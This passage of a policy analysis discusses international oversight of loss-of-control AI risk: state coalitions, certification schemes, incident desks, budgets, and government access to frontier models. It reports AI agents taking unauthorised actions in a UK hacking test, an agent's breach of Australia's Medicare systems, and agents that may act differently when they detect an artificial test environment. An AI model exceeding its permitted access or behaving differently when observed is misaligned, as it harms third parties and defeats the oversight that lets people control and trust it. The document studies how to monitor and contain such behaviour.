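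The proposed institution would cover verification and perhaps reporting. Convening states is weaker than declaring an emergency, since it doesn't oblige governments to do anything after they meet. The leaders addressed their demand for mandatory tests to companies, but only governments can make a test mandatory. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call isn't binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The organisers chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown in AI development, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026).

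News reports disagree about how many countries signed. At the launch, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) reported 22 leaders from 20 countries. InfoCom wrote of 22 countries, and a day after the launch Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the European Commission. The original list has 22 names, but two are Finnish and one is Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, so 20 countries is correct for the launch. The higher figures probably come from counting names as countries. Another country could also have joined overnight, since the leaders left the text open to further endorsements.

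Støre said that Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney agreed by text message within ten minutes (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*). This shows how fast a club can form, although agreeing to a nonbinding document is easy. Carney has proposed his own "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits. Zeff and colleagues describe the leaders as a Western club, but the signatories also included Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

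Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both this call and the Paris Call, so they could form the core of a club. Five of the Network's ten members also signed this call: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and, through the Commission, the EU. The other five, France, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US, did not sign at the launch.

Stubb would personally prefer an institution like the IAEA within the UN, but he left the form open so that people would not reject the idea merely because of the UN's involvement, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Støre looked to the G7 and to Britain's coming G20 presidency because he considers both groups more focused than the UN. The G20 is an attractive middle option because it is much smaller than the UN but includes both the United States and China. Prime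 Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the presidency to broker a global agreement on AI, Stanciuc reports, although his government had not signed the call. However, the G20 works by consensus, so either power could block an agreement.

### What Washington and Beijing will accept

President Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". After meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington that week, Trump said about cooperating with China, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot".

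At home, Trump has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Associated Press reported. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so the accord covers more of the leading developers than any of the international declarations. But nobody can enforce it in court, and it gives other governments no right to see what the auditors find.

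The United States does accept some cooperation on incidents. American and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). At the summit a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed on a hotline for alerting each other to high-risk incidents. They also agreed to a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In mid-November, the United States was gathering allies for its pact on AI supply chains ahead of further talks between Trump and Xi.

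The hotline could be very valuable if an escaped agent attacked a power grid in either country, because the other government could quickly say that it had not ordered the attack. But it connects only those two governments, so Australia would not have learned of the Medicare breach through it. Neither government has to let anyone else verify what it reports.

China did not sign the Finnish and Norwegian call either, but it supports international oversight within the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that states should form a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". He also criticised "exclusive small circles" in technology. The Irish Times took this as a reference to Pax Silica, an American-led effort to make AI and chip supply chains less dependent on China. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with a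 provisional headquarters in Shanghai. China presented the organization partly as a way to help developing countries benefit from AI.

Supporting global governance has so far required China to give up little. A draft agreement that let foreign experts inspect the logs of Moonshot or DeepSeek would test that support better. A Chinese-led organisation might reach countries that distrust Western groups, but Trump's position makes it hard to imagine the United States joining. If China and the United States each formed their own group, each group might receive only half of the reports about an AI agent that had spread across both.

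Stanford University's AI100 project concluded in November that rules to address AI's risks are possible only if the United States and China cooperate. Its report was pessimistic because both countries treat AI as a competition they have to win. It also found that international talks since the Bletchley summit had brought no progress, according to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026). The argument is convincing for limits on what developers may build, since neither country will readily accept a limit the other ignores, but less so for reporting and emergency response. A hospital can report an attack without American or Chinese permission, and twenty governments can agree to warn one another.

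Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch would rather enforce existing laws than negotiate a treaty, and his plan needs only two authorities, the EU and the US government. He argued in cash.ch that reckless behaviour would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions. But US enforcement would depend on an administration that prefers voluntary commitments, and the plan would do little about developers in China.

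### How a club can bind outsiders

A small group of states can put countries that stay outside its rules at a disadvantage, even though it can't make law for them. The Financial Action Task Force has about 40 members, yet more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards against money laundering. Much of its influence comes from two public lists. Countries on the "grey list" have serious weaknesses that they have promised to fix under its monitoring. The Task Force calls on all states to apply stricter checks to countries on the "black list", which has included North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, and to take further countermeasures in the worst cases.

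Neither of the Task Force's lists has the force of law in other countries. But banks examine payments from a listed country more closely, which makes business there slower and more expensive and gives its government a strong reason to change its laws. An AI club could publish a similar list of countries that host large data centres or frontier developers but don't require anyone to report incidents. The list would work only if somebody acted on it. Banks take the Task Force's lists seriously because their own regulators can punish them for careless dealings, and governments would have to put similar pressure on cloud companies, insurers or chip exporters.

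Trager and colleagues propose a more formal system called jurisdictional certification. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify countries whose regulators enforced them. It would not certify individual companies. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

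After some time, a state would have to write these bans into its own law to keep its certificate. States are usually tempted to leave enforcement to others, because sanctions also cost the country that imposes them. Under this rule, a state that stopped enforcing the bans would risk losing its certificate and facing the bans itself.

The organisation would leave contact with developers to national regulators, so foreign inspectors would not need to see a company's secrets. That might make the system easier for the United States to accept than an agency modelled on the IAEA. Trager and colleagues also recommend taking special care that governments do not use the monitoring to obtain a developer's technology.

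They suggested that states could agree on the structure within six months of a summit if they negotiated the standards separately. This seems optimistic, since the Council of Europe needed almost two years for a treaty with much weaker enforcement. The import ban would also be hard to apply, because a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump.

The larger problem is that the ban works best against small countries. Members could credibly threaten to exclude a small state that wanted to become a haven for reckless developers, because they could easily do without its products. But if the United States stayed outside, members would have to ban goods made with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Their own companies would suffer first, and the American government would probably retaliate.

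The market-access condition that French President Emmanuel Macron proposed in Bridgetown avoids part of this problem because it applies to companies. OpenAI could meet a condition for selling in France or Canada even if its own government refused to take part. A group of states could apply this condition by requiring any company that sells a frontier model in their markets to report serious incidents within 24 hours, wherever they occur, including those involving models it uses only internally. If Australia had belonged to such a group, the condition would have covered the Medicare breach.

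This looks like the most practical way for states to influence American developers without American consent. It risks American retaliation, given the US Commerce Department's hostility to foreign regulation and the American export orders that delayed the EU's testing. Barbados could not easily withstand retaliation alone, but a group that included the EU might. The condition would not affect a developer that sold nothing in the group's markets, such as a military laboratory.

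### Objections from the Global South

Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America have reason to be wary of small clubs of states. The Congolese foreign minister complained at the Security Council about norms that others had shaped, and that complaint applies even more to clubs than to the Council. Trager and colleagues also concede that everyone has a stake in AI governance but some lack meaningful representation.

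Some of these countries have faced this problem with the Financial Action Task Force, which put South Africa on its grey list in February 2023, removed it in October 2025, and added Kenya in February 2024. As a member of the Task Force, South Africa had a say in the rules, but many other listed countries did not. South Africa and Kenya both signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, which suggests that they don't object to common rules in principle, but they might reasonably ask who would write an AI list before agreeing to one.

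Certification could also be expensive for countries with no frontier developers, which would have little to regulate at home but would still have to enforce the import bans. If China remained uncertified, a poor country whose companies relied on free Chinese models might have to give them up or lose its own access to other markets. Trager and colleagues suggest that their proposed organisation could monitor companies for states that lack regulators, and that it or another body should help to share safe AI. These measures would help more with administrative costs than with the loss of cheap technology.

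Some governments don't want to choose between American and Chinese groups. Fu's remark about countries having to pick sides serves China's interests, but it describes a real difficulty for states that trade heavily with both. Singapore has dealt with this by joining several groups while supporting the UN. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that AI's risks cross borders and that more countries needed to be involved, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Six days after the call's launch, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that states should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, because the UN is the only top-level institution with universal membership. He also suggested an international institution for common technical standards.

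The leaders who signed the Finnish and Norwegian call tried to answer some of these concerns by writing that stronger oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, but they didn't promise any money. The parties to the Montreal Protocol went further. They restricted trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries outside the treaty, gave developing countries ten more years to comply, and in 1990 agreed on a fund to help with the cost. The trade restrictions gave China and India a reason to join, but both had also pressed for financial help and joined only after securing it, China in 1991 and India in 1992.

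### A club that opens in stages

States don't have to settle the final membership at the start. Trager and colleagues recommend that smaller groups consider starting alone, with a plan to admit others later, while talks among all states continue. They think a smaller group could help the wider talks, presumably because a government holding out for weaker rules would see that the others have an alternative.

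For an AI risk owner, the stages could depend on how sensitive the information is. The table is a proposal based on the severity scale and incident desk discussed for the Network.

| Stage | Which countries could join | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Any country | Run an office that others can reach at any hour, use the common severity scale and receive basic warnings |
| Reporting | Countries that legally require developers to report serious incidents | Pass on each serious report within 24 hours |
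| Testing | Countries with qualified evaluators and adequate protection for secrets | Exchange detailed test results, logs and information about weaknesses in safeguards |

The United States and China could both join the contact stage without accepting inspections or common limits on development. They have already agreed to warn each other, so they would only need to extend those warnings to other countries. Joining would be politically difficult for Washington if it looked like global governance, but an exchange of emergency telephone numbers is hard to describe that way.

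Members should publish the conditions for each stage and let any country that meets them join. Under the Council of Europe's convention, by contrast, any party could veto an invitation to China after the treaty enters into force. Publishing the conditions would make the club look less like an alliance, although members could still argue about whether a country protects secrets well enough.

A drawback of opening in stages is that the first members write the rules, and countries that join later have to accept them or stay outside. Countries at the contact stage should therefore have a vote on the severity scale and on what a basic warning contains, since those are the parts they would use. A fixed date for reviewing the membership would also help, because a small group that is satisfied with its arrangement has little reason to admit others.

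### Whether agreement has to wait for a crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. There is good historical support for this. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. SARS prompted changes to the International Health Regulations, and the September 11 attacks prompted changes to the Financial Action Task Force's standards.

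The Hugging Face attack was a small test of whether the argument holds for AI. Chatham House had published its analysis in March, before the attack. Within about ten weeks of the attack, twenty countries had called for a new institution, the Security Council had debated loss of control, and the United States and China had agreed on their hotline. The attack therefore made governments much more active. It didn't persuade them to accept binding duties, though a worse incident might.

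Waiting for a catastrophe before negotiating would be dangerous, since the first one might be irreversible. Governments under pressure may also choose badly, for example by banning whatever caused the last accident while ignoring what could cause the next. And if an AI agent from one country had killed people in another, the two governments might be too busy blaming each other to negotiate.

The older cases also suggest that preparation helps states use a crisis quickly. The Task Force could act within weeks because it already had members, staff and a working method. Humanitarian agencies could name lead organisations within months of their critical review in 2005 because their heads already met in a standing committee. Chatham House's argument is about rapid, global progress, so it is compatible with slower work by a smaller group beforehand. A club could open the contact stage now, practise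 with minor incidents, and draft a universal reporting duty that other states could adopt quickly if a serious incident changed their minds.

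## Money, staff and access to models

Countries that agree to warn one another also need someone who can check the warnings. A body responsible for loss-of-control risk would need staff on duty at all hours, specialists who can read an AI agent's transcripts, and computers to reproduce the agent's behaviour. It would also need access to companies' models and logs.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, recalled how Parliament had tried to protect children in the mills of the Industrial Revolution. Its first laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Britain created a factory inspectorate, with only four inspectors at first for thousands of mills. The law let them enter a mill while it was running, which mattered at least as much as their number. Governments have now hired people to inspect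 AI, but most of these inspectors still need a company's permission to examine its models.

### What existing bodies have

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government body of its kind, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy and operations staff. It also has priority access to national computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, which a new international body would have to rent or borrow. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the whole workforce at roughly 100 in May, but that figure may include only technical staff.

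In June 2025 the British government allotted the institute £240 million (Civil Service World, *Spending Review*), which is £80 million a year if it covers three years, or £60 million a year if it covers four. In October 2026 ministers added £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), or another £40 million a year if that also covers three years.

Going by Transformer and the Associated Press, the American centre has an eighth to a sixth as much money as the British institute, or roughly £8 million to £11 million a year. The table adds other AI bodies and, for scale, three older organisations, whose figures are rounded.

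| Body | Year | Resources | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Before the increase of October 2026 | £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | Testing, research, grants and advice to government |
| US centre | 2026 | About £8 million to £11 million a year, inferred from the British figure | Testing and standards |
| EU AI Office | 2026 | About 125 staff | Many subjects, including copyright |
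| Japan's institute | 2025 | A few dozen staff | Guidance and testing methods |
| UN Panel | 2026 | No new budget; existing UN resources and voluntary contributions | Support for 40 experts |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Mid-2020s | About €80 million a year; about 500 staff | Inspections, destruction of weapons and help for member states |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Mid-2020s | More than €400 million a year; about 2,500 staff | Its regular budget, of which over a third pays for verification |
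| World Health Organization | 2026–27 | $4.2 billion for two years | Core health programmes, of which outbreaks are only a part |

The chemical weapons organisation is the most useful comparison. It costs about as much as the British institute and employs several times as many people. Its inspectors also visit private chemical plants, because the treaty requires member states to let them in. No AI body on the list has a similar international right of access.

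### A budget for a small owner

Suppose the body responsible for catastrophic AI risk runs the incident desk and severity scale proposed for the Network, investigates reports and tests frontier models. It would also lend experts to governments that have none, but it wouldn't pay for containment, relief or compensation.

Staffing one post around the clock takes five and a half people, because a year has 8,760 hours and one employee works about 1,600 of them after leave, illness and training. The number of reports is harder to estimate, but 100 a year is a cautious minimum, since OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. If each report occupies two people for a week, the owner needs five investigators.

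The low estimate assumes an average cost of £150,000 per employee, including pension, equipment and recruitment, and the high estimate assumes £250,000. Both assume that a long test run costs £500 in model use.

| Item | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Incident desk | Two posts always staffed, 11 people: £1.65 million | Four posts, 22 people: £5.5 million |
| Investigators | 100 reports, 5 people: £0.75 million | 400 reports, 20 people: £5 million |
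| Evaluation team | 15 people: £2.25 million | 50 people: £12.5 million |
| Managers, lawyers and security staff | 9 people: £1.35 million | 18 people: £4.5 million |
| Computing | 2,000 test runs, plus £1 million for servers: £2 million | 20,000 test runs, plus £5 million for servers: £15 million |
| Secure premises | Rooms in an existing institute: £1 million | A separate site with isolated networks: £5 million |
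| Travel | 50 trips at £4,000: £0.2 million | 300 trips at £5,000: £1.5 million |
| Reserve of 10 per cent | £0.9 million | £4.9 million |
| **Total per year** | **£10.1 million** | **£53.9 million** |

The low total is close to what the American centre seems to have, and the high total is less than the British institute had before its increase. If the Network's ten members shared the cost equally, each would pay between £1 million and £5.4 million a year. Britain's 2026 Budget included £40 million, an amount comparable to these totals, for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to rogue agents at home, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. That sum may cover several years.

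With the low budget, the body's fifteen evaluators could not test every frontier model each time a company updated it, so they would mostly check and combine the work of national institutes. Reports would also arrive unevenly, because a developer that searches its old logs may find dozens of incidents in a week, as OpenAI's review of past runs suggests. The desk would then have to borrow staff from the institutes. Still, these sums are small for governments, so a shortage of money would be a poor reason to leave no body responsible for catastrophic AI risk.

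### Pay and secrecy

Pay is the assumption most likely to be too low. The British institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for a civil servant. AI developers in San Francisco advertise several hundred thousand dollars for comparable work, not counting shares. If the owner had to pay each of its 50 evaluators £500,000 to compete, the high total would rise to about £68 million.

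The body probably wouldn't have to match the companies' pay entirely. The British institute has recruited from intelligence agencies, universities and technology firms, and its senior researchers include former team leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some people will accept lower pay for public work, especially if it gives them access to models they could not otherwise study. But an evaluator who hopes to return to a developer has a reason to go easy on it. A rule forbidding such moves for two years would reduce the conflict but make hiring harder. Secondments from national institutes would be simpler, since the evaluators would have posts to go back to.

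Secrecy further limits the choice of staff. An evaluator may learn how a company trains its models, or how to make one produce instructions for a weapon. National institutes can rely on security clearances, but these usually depend on nationality, and an international body that hired only cleared Americans and Britons would lose much of its claim to be international. The nuclear agency has its own confidentiality rules for inspectors of many nationalities. A body responsible for AI risk could adopt similar rules and have evaluators work on the developer's or a host institute's machines, taking away only their findings. Academics also expect to publish, and will be reluctant to join a body whose host government can stop them, as the White House stopped its own centre from publishing.

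### What the British test runs revealed

When the public version of a model refuses a dangerous request, an evaluator can't easily tell whether the model lacks the ability or a safeguard stopped it. With safeguards off, the evaluator can see what the model would attempt if the safeguards failed, or if somebody stole the model and removed them. The British institute has had this kind of access, and The Star reports that it found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

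The institute's hacking exercise of July 2026 is a good example of the value and the danger. Agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Kommersant's *Politico*, an article about American restrictions on the institute, counts 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The two counts are compatible if some agents acted more than once in a run.

An average across models would hide the concentration in one model. A government could reasonably ask Anthropic for an explanation before a wider release. It could not calculate how often Mythos 5 misbehaves from these figures alone, because it would also need to know how many of the 122 runs used that model. It also could not assume that the version on sale would do the same with its safeguards on.

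The agents had internet access, so their actions reached people who had not agreed to take part in a test. Evaluators could avoid this by using a closed copy of the internet, but an agent may behave differently if it detects that the environment is artificial. A sensible compromise would be to start in a closed environment and open only the connections a test needs, with a person monitoring the test and an automatic way to stop it.

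The institute's staff took an hour to shut the exercise down, which is quick for people but perhaps not for software. The security company CrowdStrike found that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they compromised to a second, and the fastest took 27 seconds (Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus urged to strengthen cyber defences as AI threats accelerate* (2026)). An owner that tests models with safeguards off must therefore pay for containment as good as it would demand of a developer.

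### Access by agreement

Nearly all government testing before release has relied on voluntary agreements. The American institute signed early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. These gave it access to major models before and after release but were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The institute planned to give the developers feedback together with its British counterpart, which had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

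When access is voluntary, a company that trusts the evaluators may reduce a model's safeguards for testing, explain odd results and fix a weakness within days, whereas a company that is only obeying an order may do the minimum. But voluntary access also lets the company decide which models to share and when, and its home government can change those decisions.

The second weakness became apparent in September 2026. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which cites Politico. An unnamed American official said the White House wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

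Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, saying that only certain American organisations had access to it. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to some leading models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Mythos 5.1, however, was highly capable, and an earlier Anthropic model had accounted for most of the unauthorised actions in July.

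The American reason has some merit, because a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software could help whoever receives it first. A government may want to repair its own systems before foreign officials can use the model. But that justifies delaying an ally's tests by a few weeks, not vetoing them. The White House also got Anthropic to comply without a new law. According to Kommersant, the companies had to choose between restricting the institute and angering President Trump.

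On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day, Narayan announced that Britain had retained access to the most powerful models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he partly credited a gathering of AI developers that King Charles had hosted in Scotland.

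The evidence for the reversal is good but incomplete. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports Narayan as saying that the institute was testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the American request had named OpenAI and Anthropic. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* said that testing had "resumed", although de Zoete's letter shows that it had never stopped completely. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said one had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when relying on another country's technology.

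Britain regained its access within weeks because it has a large institute, a close alliance with Washington and a king who can host chief executives. An international body would lack these advantages unless its members used their influence on its behalf. It should at least ask for written agreements that limit how long a developer's home government can take to review the sharing of a model. After that period, the developer could share the model unless the government gave specific reasons for refusing.

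### The EU's legal powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents and information from a developer (Article 91). If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's interface or other technical means (Article 92). A panel of scientists that advises the Office can prompt a systemic-risk investigation with a formal alert.

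The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

These are the strongest access powers that any member of the Network has over foreign developers, and they don't depend on the developers' goodwill. But they are limited in dealing with loss of control. The Act regulates models that companies place on the European market, so the Commission's position is weaker with prototypes and models used only internally. Each formal request must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, which is proper for a regulator but slow during an attack. The Commission's powers also apply to the company, so an American export order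 can force the company to break either American or EU rules. The EU's long wait for Mythos suggests that companies will obey the US government first.

An international owner could still benefit from these powers. The Commission could appoint the owner's evaluators as independent experts if they met the Act's conditions on expertise and independence. They would then have legal backing to examine a model, although the Act's confidentiality rules would apply.

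### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that developers host third-party evaluators, who would work inside the company instead of visiting after an accident. He committed his own company, Anthropic, to hosting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

An evaluator with a permanent desk and access to logs could fill the largest gap in the other arrangements, which do little about training and internal use. Pre-release tests start when a model is nearly finished, and the EU's powers mainly concern models on the market. The evaluator could look for unauthorised actions every week, and would have known of the Medicare breach by 12 August, when OpenAI's security team had documented it.

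Whether Australia would have heard any sooner depends on the evaluator's contract. If the developer could forbid disclosure, the evaluator would have stayed silent too. The contract should let evaluators alert the incident desk without the developer's permission, within agreed limits on trade secrets. The developer could pay for evaluators through a common fund, but someone else should choose them, and the developer should not be able to dismiss them for an unwelcome report.

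American bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, and they have worried that examiners who work in a bank's offices come to adopt its management's views. Rotating the AI evaluators every year or two would reduce this risk. More importantly, bank examiners are public officials with legal powers, whereas the evaluators depend on a promise that AI developers could withdraw.

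### Evidence from the party under investigation

Even with good access to models, a body assigned the risk would get most of its information from developers. Many of the organisations that OpenAI notified may, like Services Australia, have been unaware that an agent had been in their systems.

Funding can increase this dependence. Britain is investing £100 million in a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and HM Treasury says that OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for free use of their models. That is fair for a research laboratory, but an owner that might have to accuse the same companies of concealing an incident should not accept credits that they can withdraw. States could instead require developers to give the owner's evaluators free use of their models on fixed terms.

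New reporting duties would also help, but they are uncertain. In October a new American AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The rule would matter a great deal if Washington enforced it by law and passed the reports on. Britain is considering amending its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that organisations report serious AI incidents and near misses.

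Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out that the British plan contained "no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She told IT Pro, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that the duty might apply only to the operators of essential services, who are the victims. Her criticism is right about developers' logs, but victims' reports would still be worth having because they, like cloud companies' records, are among the few sources that a developer can't edit. Governments could require both the operators and the cloud companies to keep logs for long enough to be useful, and a year would have been ample for the Medicare breach.

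### Response teams in rich and poor countries

An alert also has to reach somebody who can act on it. Gill, the UN envoy, counted 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. These teams handle computer security incidents, such as intrusions and ransomware, for a whole country or for a single company, bank or university. They do not specialize in AI, but they would usually be the first to deal with an AI agent that broke into a server.

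The 500 teams can't all be national teams, because the World Bank classes fewer than 90 economies as high-income. The count must include several teams per country, and may reflect the membership of FIRST, the teams' international forum, to which many companies belong. The ratio therefore exaggerates the gap between governments. The figure of six teams in low-income countries is more worrying. There are about 25 low-income economies, so even if each team were in a different country, about 19 countries would have none in the count.

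Having a team isn't enough either. The Digital Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body, studied national cyber defences in a September 2026 report that Cyprus Mail summarises. Cyprus requires an early warning within six hours and a fuller report within 72, but the organisation cautioned that a deadline achieves little if the people who receive the report can't act. Costa Rica, then a middle-income country, suffered badly from ransomware in 2022 even though it had a national strategy, a response team and an audit that had identified the ministry that later failed. The response at ten institutions cost about 14 times what they had spent on cybersecurity the year before. According to the organisation, the country lacked adequate funding, an operational plan and an enforceable duty to report.

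An owner could not close this gap from the budget above. If a basic national team had ten people at £40,000 each, including equipment, 19 new teams would cost £7.6 million a year, or three quarters of the low total. Aid donors and development banks would be better placed to pay for them. The teams would also be useful against ordinary criminals every day, so the money is easier to justify than a reserve for rare AI emergencies.

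The incident desk could serve as the first contact for countries that do not yet have such teams. If an agent attacked a hospital in one of these countries, the desk could call the developer or cloud company on the hospital's behalf and tell hospital staff by phone which machines to disconnect. The staff would still have to find and disconnect the machines themselves.
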